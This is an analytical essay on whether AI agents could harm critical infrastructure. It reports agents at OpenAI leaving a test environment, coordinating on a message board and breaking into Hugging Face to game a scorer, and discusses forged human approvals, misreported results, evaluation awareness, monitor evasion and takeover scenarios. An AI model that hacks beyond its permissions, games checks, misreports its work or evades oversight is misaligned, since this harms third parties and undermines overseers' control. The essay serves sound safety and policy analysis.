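But the false approval is still a concern, because requiring a person to approve dangerous commands is one of the most obvious protections for a control room. An agent that forges the approval to finish its task removes that protection just as an agent trying to cause a blackout would. These cases are therefore stronger evidence about the fourth condition, the failure to stop a system, than about the first.

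Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goal. Analysis of its internal workings indicated that it registered the actions as transgressive while carrying them out. This suggests that the actions were not simple misunderstandings and that more knowledge of the rules would not have prevented them.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's evaluations of its own models. The company reported in June that Mythos 5 showed more aligned behaviour than other developers' models. If that is right, the figures for Claude may make the industry as a whole look safer than it is, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in a comparison that favours its own model.

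In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after outside evaluators caught incidents in cybersecurity tests that its own tests had missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is still low for the next version, released in November. This agreement carries some weight because Mowshowitz often criticises the company's judgements and disputes another one in the same article.

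### When the model recognises the test

The newest models add to the concern about Haiku 4.5. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether the model treats a situation as a test and lets that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the results across four models.

| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to affect a choice |
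|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, either in direction or in size. The direction isn't obvious. A model that thinks it is being watched might behave better, but one that thinks nobody is real might play the villain more freely.

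One small experiment suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can greatly affect how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and recorded how often they cheated. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the sentence and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% without it and 7% with it.

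peralice describes the work as very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison uses a single task and a single added sentence, which had been the most telling change in earlier work. Cheating on a programming task is also a long way from harming people. Still, if the same thing happened in a test of blackmail, a developer could measure a rate about five times lower than the true one.

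On the wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Fable 5.2 looked so honest at first that peralice suspected the graders were raising false alarms. A closer look showed that it had misdescribed some of its solutions by giving numbers slightly different from those in its code.

Test designers could try to make their scenarios more realistic or hide the signs that a scenario is a test, but they may not be able to keep up as models improve. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at completing a covert side task without detection, and at controlling the reasoning text that monitors read. It considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Being able to hide something doesn't imply that a model wants to, but it makes a test that finds no harmful behavior less informative.

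### The missing power-grid experiment

None of the experiments above takes place in a power station or a waterworks. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on safety checks for agents that run local electricity grids, surveys some of the research on AI agents in such settings. In one study, people manipulated teams of AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room over several rounds of conversation, until the operators lost critical safety functions. In another, AI agents planned coordinated attacks on an industrial test site. Other researchers have built checks that examine an agent's commands before they reach a simulated grid, or that keep the agent from bypassing approvals.

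These studies concern either attackers who misuse or mislead an AI system or the safeguards around it. They don't appear to measure how often a model would choose to disrupt a service to pursue its own goal. The US Department of Energy has released a testbed for evaluating AI agents in operational technology environments, so measuring this should be feasible.

The gap matters because it is hard to guess whether models would choose harm more or less often than in the blackmail tests. Blackmail takes one email, and almost any reader would recognise it as wrong. A blackout might take dozens of steps, which gives a model many chances to stop, and the possible harm to hospitals is obvious. But operators open breakers for good reasons every day, so each command could look routine. A model that would never write a threatening letter might still open enough breakers to cause a blackout.

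A useful experiment would put an agent in charge of a simulated grid for a long period, give it an ordinary goal such as keeping one large customer supplied, and then have its operators give orders that conflict with that goal. The agent should also have several harmless ways to respond. If it still cut off a district, that would be much stronger evidence that models choose to cause harm than blackmail by a model with no other option.

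### From a test rate to a rate in use

Even a perfect version of that experiment would measure only how often a model does harm once it is in a certain situation. To get the rate in use, one also has to know how often the situation arises:

Harmful acts = number of tasks × share of tasks with the situation × rate of harm in that situation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model does harm in 80% of runs of a staged scenario, but only one real task in ten million resembles that scenario. In a billion tasks, the model would face the situation 100 times and do harm 80 times. A second model does harm in only 1% of runs of a different scenario, but one real task in 10,000 resembles it. In a billion tasks, the second model would do harm 1,000 times, more than twelve times as often as the first, despite its far better test score.

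Anthropic's own figures for the 5.1 model show how much the setting matters.

| Behaviour | Setting | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to guess login details | Test tasks with a login page and no password | 100% of runs |
| More serious attempts to get past the login | The same tasks | About 20% of runs |
| Clear-cut misuse of login details, or attempts at it | All training tasks | 0.43% of episodes |
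| Working around a restriction | Use by Anthropic's staff | Under 0.01% of outputs |

The rows measure different things, so the ratios between them are meaningless. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that the model habitually misbehaves, or, from only the last, that it is almost perfectly obedient. Even the last figure allows for up to 100 cases per million outputs.

Even if a model does no harm in n independent trials, its true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. A hundred trials without harm are consistent with a rate of 3%, and ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such trials. The trials would also have to be truly different from one another, whereas the tests that Anthropic distrusted for Haiku 4.5 were many similar variants of three stories. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations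 to characterise well.

A staged scenario can therefore show that a model is capable of choosing harm, and whether a change in training or instructions makes that choice less common in the same scenario. It isn't enough to estimate P(G), the probability of a harmful goal in the formula for expected loss, because that would require knowing how often real agents face such a conflict. Anthropic also acknowledges that it is still difficult to reliably find the most concerning behaviours before release.

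<!-- Note for the editor: the researcher's tool refused the agentic misalignment paper and said not to seek it elsewhere, so this section does not use Anthropic's own post on the same study (S6). It therefore lacks the model-by-model blackmail rates, the details of how the lethal scenario worked and the effect of the explicit instruction not to do harm. The Betley et al. paper was also refused, so its design, rates and proposed explanation are missing too. -->

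## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked a real company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. They were taking a cybersecurity test and were trying to cheat on it. The blackmail experiments were also tests, but nobody had designed this one to tempt the agents into doing harm.

Two detailed accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. This was too much text to read in the time, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6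 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

### From an impossible test to a real attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets software with a particular security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out how much its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

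Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw in the target program offered no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs, according to METR. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks.

OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task used a service it shared with other agents to leave a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

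The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had found the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. In the process, they left their test environment and interfered with some of the records of their actions.

The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier attempts at the test, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login details for Hugging Face accounts and shared them. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

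The two accounts differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks most of them mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model identified an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so most apparently wanted both.

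The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found the flag. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. This is close to Taylor's prediction that a model would carry out difficult steps competently as part of a plan that makes no sense.

### An unwanted goal that came from the task

OpenAI gave the agents the main goal of passing the test. The agents derived a second goal from it that OpenAI had not intended, which was to break into other people's computers to learn about the scorer. This second goal counts as harmful because the agents pursued it for days and it led to harm. Many of them recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

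Agents in training had built an earlier message board in May, which OpenAI erased in early July while repairing the service. Within days, new agents had built another. The agent that started the new board didn't seem to be continuing the old one, so the model itself, and not just one agent, probably had a lasting tendency to do this. In its technical report, OpenAI says that some agents had earned rewards in training for breaking out of the limits of their tasks, and that such behaviour became more common as training went on.

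The comparison p × S + (1 − p) × F > B helps to explain why the impossible tasks mattered so much. An agent that cannot solve its task gets nothing by following the rules, so B is zero and even a poor plan looks better. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that a model had solved. A grid operator could create the same pressure by accident, for example by telling an agent to keep every customer supplied during a shortage.

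The evidence is mixed for Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and protect itself. Of the 100 agents that METR had classified, 66 showed an interest in login details or shared computers beyond any immediate use. But some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One of these volunteers reasoned that its prospects were "already near zero". These agents treated continuing to run as a means to a good score, and were willing to give it up when they thought they could no longer get one. Threatening to switch off such an agent might do little to deter it.

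### What the attack shows about capability

The attack is stronger evidence than the results on AISI's undefended ranges because Hugging Face is a real company whose staff and software were monitoring for intruders. The agents found previously unknown flaws and used them to reach further into the company's systems. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. These failures didn't stop the agents because they quickly replaced each failed approach with another.

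The attack is also the best evidence so far on coordination, which GovAI considers the main obstacle to a catastrophic attack on a grid. The agents divided the work among themselves without anyone organising them, and one coordinator gave out hundreds of assignments. METR thinks they reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

The agents were far from perfectly organised, though. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. Most of the 700 also worked on one company at a time, whereas GovAI's $100 billion blackout would require attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Hugging Face has no turbines or pumps, and its servers are the kind of computer that AI models handle best, so the attack provides almost no evidence about whether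 agents could learn how a particular power station works.

### Weak isolation and a late response

The agents had the opportunity to attack because OpenAI had not isolated them well enough and had given them several days to work. An AI system acting against its developer's wishes would usually need to steal computing power, but these agents didn't because OpenAI was already paying for the test. Some Hugging Face users had also left their login details exposed on the internet.

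OpenAI later tested how much its usual instructions and software would have helped, and found that they could reduce a model's tendency to break into computers during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but it depends on the operator keeping those protections on. The reduction also may not prevent a group attack, because one agent can share what it finds with hundreds of others.

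OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
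| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by the agents crashed a shared service | OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| 19 July | An alert revealed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the test and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the first message on the new board and six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. During those six days, agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster (a group of linked computers).

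None of the agents is known to have alerted a person. METR's search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered reporting what was happening. Some decided it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A company that runs many agents therefore can't count on them to report one another, at least unless it trains them to and gives them a way to reach someone.

It is also unclear how much people did to end the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process shut them down. Most of the activity was over by the time Hugging Face removed the remaining agents.

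OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' reasoning but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if that is true, an alert helps only if someone has the authority to stop the system and is willing to use it. Staff received the June alert and let the test continue.

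Safeguards, by contrast, hindered Hugging Face's defenders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused because the data contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A utility might need to have a similar model ready before an attack.

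Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first got data from one of its servers. That might be fast enough to stop an attacker who needs weeks to study a power station, as the intruders in Ukraine and Poland did, but it would be far too slow to stop a cascading failure that someone had already set off.

### What the agents did not do

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data and code. The company had to rebuild some computers and replace many passwords and keys, but it found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. The damage was limited, and the agents did not attack a power grid, water system or other critical infrastructure.

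Some agents held back for ethical reasons. One noticed that it could delete or reboot Hugging Face's servers and chose not to, but continued the rest of the attack. Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher and ask for access to data, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack. Carreira says that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates it. But OpenAI says that some agents took destructive actions to stop others from transferring private data.

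This restraint is good news, because an agent that is reluctant to reboot a server might also be reluctant to open a circuit breaker. But destroying the servers would not have helped these agents and might have made them lose the access they wanted, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of what they would have done if causing an outage had been the best way to pass the test.

An agent's ethical doubts could also be short-lived. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. In a control room, accepting another agent's message as permission would bypass the requirement for human approval, just as a forged approval would.

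The nearest thing to an infrastructure failure was the outage on 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded a service that other work at OpenAI depended on. This was a small example of disruption as a side effect, and there is no evidence that the agents meant to crash the service.

### Halfway to a takeover, or cheating and poor security?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the incident was far more serious than any earlier public case of misalignment. Six months earlier, a typical case of reward hacking involved a single agent editing a test or looking up an answer. Cotra wrote in a personal capacity that, compared with such cases, the July attack seems "more than 50% of the way" to a complete AI takeover.

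Cotra argues that another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. The agents would weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company handed more work to AI, the agents would gradually gain control of the company, and eventually of the governments and armies that depended on its systems. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step, the hidden operation, by about the end of February 2027, but does not predict a takeover by then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also extrapolated from the incident to much larger attacks.

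Others see a more ordinary failure, in which models that tend to cheat were working in a badly sealed environment. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, calls it "more of a containment story than an attacker story". *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes a similar criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants. Khlaaf says the test environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could use a connected service to download software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their high-risk systems from the internet, and Khlaaf thinks technology companies have a very different idea of what is safe.

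Both readings can be partly right. Poor isolation explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they attacked it. METR looked at 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack. Better isolation would have contained the agents' tendency to join, but would not have removed it.

Cotra's percentage is hard to assess because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. The argument also depends on agents hiding from people over a long period. METR found many attempts to deceive the automated scorer, but only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to avoid human detection. Cotra accepts this but thinks the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had been worried about people catching them. METR's findings are less certain because the AI model it used for its analysis may have exaggerated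 how well the agents coordinated or made their deception look more innocent than it was.

Khlaaf's criticism is more immediately useful for infrastructure, because an AI system can be cut off from a utility's controllers without anyone knowing the system's goals. But not every utility isolates its OT as strictly as a nuclear plant does. An agent in a water utility with poorly separated networks might face weaker barriers than OpenAI's agents did.

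### Similar incidents at other organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. On 30 July, it reported that this first review had found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models had been working in, or with, a test environment run by the security company Irregular.

These cases were closer to malfunctions. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the environment's settings gave it access. According to Fortune (2026), Claude believed it was still in the simulation and got into the real systems by basic methods, such as trying weak passwords.

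This adds to the problem of models that recognise tests, because a model used to simulations could also mistake a real water plant for one. Its reluctance to hurt people would not protect anyone if it operated on the assumption that no people were there.

The UK's AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) and that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), says the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

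Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the models in Anthropic's incidents reached the internet because of a mistake, whereas AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's agents therefore didn't have to escape from anything, and their case is evidence about how models use access rather than how they get it.

The day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it revealed another case, in which it had paused an unreleased model that left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview's well-known escape in April is weaker evidence of an unwanted goal. As Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) explains, the testers had told that model to try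 to escape, although they had not asked it to publish details of what it had done.

So models from at least two developers have acted against real targets without permission, and such behaviour is not limited to the research model that attacked Hugging Face. But all the attacks on outside organisations happened during cybersecurity tests, in which the models were told to hack something and ran without some of their safeguards. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would attack anyone while doing office work or helping to run a power grid.

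### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

The public knows about the attack partly because OpenAI chose to disclose its role. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report serious safety incidents. But Booth explains that the laws cover only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The attack did not meet either threshold.

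Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and the law, told Booth that the reporting threshold is so high that companies will have to report only the worst incidents. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, says that the version New York's legislature passed would have covered this attack, but that lobbying weakened the final law. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that European rules may not cover the research model that carried out most of the attack, a model OpenAI never meant to release.

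High reporting thresholds make the tail risk harder to estimate. Engineers learn about rare disasters partly from near misses, and there are no AI-caused blackouts to study. If an AI agent got into a small water utility's controllers and left without changing anything, engineers could learn a lot from the incident, but the agent's developer might not have to report it under either state law.

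## AI systems that infrastructure operators install themselves

OpenAI's agents had to find working login details before they could get into Hugging Face's servers. An AI system that a utility installs already has some access, so its opportunity to cause harm depends on what the utility lets it do. A system that can only send forecasts to an engineer has far less opportunity to cause a blackout than one that can open a circuit breaker.

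### What operators use AI for

Utilities mostly use AI for advice. They use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment needs maintenance first, as Wilden reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (2026). Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper, for example, is moving towards AI forecasting in partnership with Google. Other projects bring AI closer to the control room. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US Department of Energy funding for tools that would help manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

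The most useful overview is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published this guidance on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries.

| Where the AI runs | Typical uses | Who usually acts on the result |
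|---|---|---|
| Controllers beside the equipment | Small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state | The controller |
| Supervisory systems for one process | Spotting early signs of a fault | Operators, after an alert |
| Supervisory systems for a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, making recommendations | Operators and maintenance crews |
| Business networks | Language models and agents that streamline office work, analyse OT data or detect threats | Office staff or the AI system |

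The AI systems closest to the equipment are typically small predictive models with a single task. A model that has only learned to recognise a failing pump can make mistakes, but it won't plan an attack. Language models and agents are more plausible candidates for a harmful goal, and they usually work on business networks with data exported from the OT. The risk would grow if operators moved agents closer to the equipment. Some systems on business networks may already be able to affect OT, because CISA's examples of AI on those networks include autonomous defence of both office computers and OT.

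An AI system that only gives advice could still do some harm. Suppose a grid operator schedules 30,000 megawatts of generation because an AI system forecasts that much demand, and keeps another 2,000 in reserve. If demand turns out to be 33,000, the operator has to find 1,000 megawatts elsewhere or cut off customers. A system that often made errors this large would soon lose the operator's trust, because the operator can compare each day's forecast with actual demand. A system with a harmful goal would have to be accurate until a day when supplies were tight, and then make one large error. The operator could guard against that by checking a second, independent forecast.

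Advice from AI seems to have contributed to outages in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes how, within about a week, people lost access to their email, bank transactions stalled and a communications failure grounded flights for hours. Officials said the outages did not result from a coordinated cyberattack. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner's office linked the bank outages, and another at the National Security Agency, to botched security patches. AI tools had found so many software flaws that staff were rushing to fix them before attackers could use them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors for this work, on top of 3,000 of its own staff.

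People applied these patches, so a human was already making the final decision. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees "a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. Steinhauer may well be right that the patches were worth the disruption. But requiring a person to approve each AI recommendation gives limited protection if thousands of employees receive a flood of them and can't check what they will do.

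### Human approval and manual fallback

CISA and its partners nevertheless advise operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) unless a person is involved in the decision. They think language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in OT, partly because these models can make up information. If an AI system does change how equipment is controlled, the agencies recommend building in points where a person has to intervene, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold.

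They also want any process that uses the AI to be able to go back to ordinary automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance has to get before this happens, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass it.

The agencies' advice on data flows would probably do the most to contain a system with a harmful goal. They prefer that the OT network send data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. In one of their examples, a maintenance model can read OT data but can't change anything. If that model went wrong, its output could lead a utility to replace a good generator, but it couldn't shut the generator down. The utility wouldn't need to know the model's goals for this protection to work.

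Human approval gives weaker protection, partly because people are slow. CISA warns that when AI directly influences the controls, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The fastest part of the 2003 cascade was over in seconds. The person approving an action also needs to understand what the system is doing, and an expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used or why it had acted. An agent may also forge an approval, as Anthropic found with one of its own models. The agencies recommend recording an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, which should make forgeries easier to detect.

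Manual fallback works only if staff still know how to run the equipment. Ukraine's grid operators ended the 2015 blackout by switching to manual control, but CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose such skills. According to Utility Dive, a New York audit of utilities' use of AI has already cited the risk of "growing dependency". Losing these skills would raise both the chance that nobody stops a failure and the damage it does, since staff would be slower to recover from it. Both are factors in the formula for expected loss, so if each doubled, the expected loss would quadruple.

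The agencies encourage operators to follow this advice but don't require it. They worry mainly about errors and hackers rather than AI systems with harmful goals, though many of the same protections would help against all three.

### Tools with more access than anyone expected

Operators can also give an AI system too much access by accident. The best-documented case happened at Amazon in December 2025, although the company denies that AI was to blame. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (the software setup in which the system ran).

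Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It says the outage affected one service, used to track cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. According to The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

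The dispute over blame makes little difference to whether an AI system had the opportunity to do damage. Amazon says the engineer had more access than expected, and Kiro was using that access. Amazon also points out that a person could have misused the same permissions, but a person might have hesitated before deleting a whole environment to make a change. Amazon now requires peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

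*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports another case, in which the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, leaving almost no time for anyone to step in. Stix and colleagues mention a milder incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. If Operator had had no means of paying, it could not have made the purchase, whether or not the training worked.

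Cyera, which sells products for controlling AI agents, counts 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which AI agents did damage without any attacker. These accidents are therefore not isolated, but their rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents were working without incident. The Amazon and Cursor cases involved ordinary computing, where a good backup can undo much of the harm, whereas restoring a water utility's software from a backup would not repair a burst main.

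### Gartner's prediction of a national shutdown

The business research company Gartner predicts in *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) that a mistake of this kind will shut down a much more important service by 2028. In its example, a badly configured model on a power grid misclassifies demand as instability and needlessly cuts off whole regions. Wam Voster, a Gartner analyst, suggests the cause might be as small as "a misplaced decimal".

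If Gartner's prediction comes true, it would show that two of the four conditions had been met: an operator had given an AI system enough access to shut down a vital service, and nobody had stopped it in time. It wouldn't show that AI systems develop harmful goals, because Gartner is describing a malfunction.

In the press release, Gartner gives no probability and doesn't explain how it arrived at the date. It also doesn't define how large or long a shutdown has to be, so people could disagree about whether the prediction had come true. Because the prediction covers many operators, it could be right even if the risk at any particular utility is tiny. As an example with invented numbers, if 1,000 operators in G20 countries each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of such a shutdown, the chance of at least one in two years would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

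Gartner also writes that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. This suggests more automatic control than most of the uses described in CISA's guidance. In that guidance, AI mainly raises alerts and makes recommendations, although small models in controllers may balance loads. If Gartner has overstated how much control AI has, a shutdown by 2028 is less likely.

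Its advice is sensible either way. Operators should test changes on a detailed simulation of their system, be able to reverse them, and have an override that only authorised people can use. An override would also help against an AI system with a harmful goal, as long as the AI could not disable it.

### Apollo's framework for limiting access

Stix and colleagues at Apollo offer a more systematic way to decide what an AI system should be able to do. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities or tendencies would lead to a loss of control, or how strong they would have to be, so the framework focuses on three things that an operator can control today.

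An AI system's deployment context is its task and its setting. A system that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps the same army choose targets. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would have severe effects and complexity or lack of time would make the failure likely to spread. Controlling a power grid is clearly high-stakes, but answering a utility's billing questions probably isn't.

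Affordances are an AI system's resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or the ability to run code. Permissions are the actions it is authorised to take with them. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can open a social media site and read posts but lacks permission to publish any. They recommend giving a system only the affordances and permissions that its task requires.

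Suppose a water utility wants an AI assistant to predict when pumps will need repair. The utility could connect the assistant to the control network and allow it to read sensor data but not to send commands. But if the assistant needs new data only once a day, the utility could export a file instead of connecting it. That would be safer, because someone might set the permissions wrongly, as happened at Amazon, and the mistake would matter much less without a connection.

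Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to develop their three degrees of loss of control (deviation, bounded and strict). They found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their cost. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at about $1.4 billion, a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 are bounded, and the other four, all about human extinction, are strict.

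By this measure, the Amazon outage was a deviation. A blackout as costly as the one in 2003, which cost the United States at least $4 billion, would be well above the threshold if an AI system that was hard to stop had caused it.

### A security system that locks everyone out

Two of the 12 scenarios concern infrastructure, and Kalra and Boudreaux wrote both in 2025. In the more expensive one, organisations quickly adopt an AI security product because it greatly reduces the number of incidents, and by 2027 it is part of many essential services. In 2028 it starts to pursue "perfect security". It floods staff with alerts, acts without waiting for them, and locks out administrators because it treats human delays as a risk.

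The new restrictions disrupt government, banking, health care and transport. When people try to shut the AI down, it treats the attempt as a threat and restricts their access further. They eventually take the affected systems offline, but recovery is slow because the AI has embedded itself in backups and in firmware, the software built into devices.

This is a harmful goal that grew out of an assigned task, like the one OpenAI's agents developed during their test. It also resembles reward hacking, because the system can keep security incidents very low by making the network unusable. The system is capable enough to resist removal but fails to detect that it is undermining the services it protects, which is the kind of uneven ability Taylor warns about.

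The system never has to break in, because its customers have already given it access. For the scenario to work, that access must let it remove administrators' accounts, change firmware and alter backups. A hospital could withhold all three permissions and still use AI to detect intruders. If it withheld only access to backups, staff could restore their computers from clean copies and recover much faster. The scenario also requires many sectors to depend on the same product, or on products that fail in the same way at about the same time.

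Stix and colleagues estimate the damage at $13.3 trillion, with a range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. The upper figure comes from Hurricane Maria, which did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017. That was 87% of the island's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produced that year. The same share of the US's GDP of $29.18 trillion is $25.4 trillion. The lower figure imagines that Hurricane Sandy had struck the whole country as hard as it struck 22 million people in New York and New Jersey in 2012. The central estimate is the average of the two:

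($1.28 trillion + $25.4 trillion) ÷ 2 = $13.3 trillion

The calculation has several weaknesses besides the fact that computer failures don't damage houses the way hurricanes do. Much of the $90 billion was damage to buildings and equipment built up over decades, so it makes little sense to treat it as a share of one year's production. Scaling by population gives a very different answer. Maria's damage came to about $27,000 for each of Puerto Rico's 3.3 million residents. The same damage per person would total about $9 trillion for 340 million Americans, and the average with Sandy would fall to about $5 trillion.

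The result also depends on the type of average used. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of 20, the ordinary average depends almost entirely on the larger one. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is $5.7 trillion.

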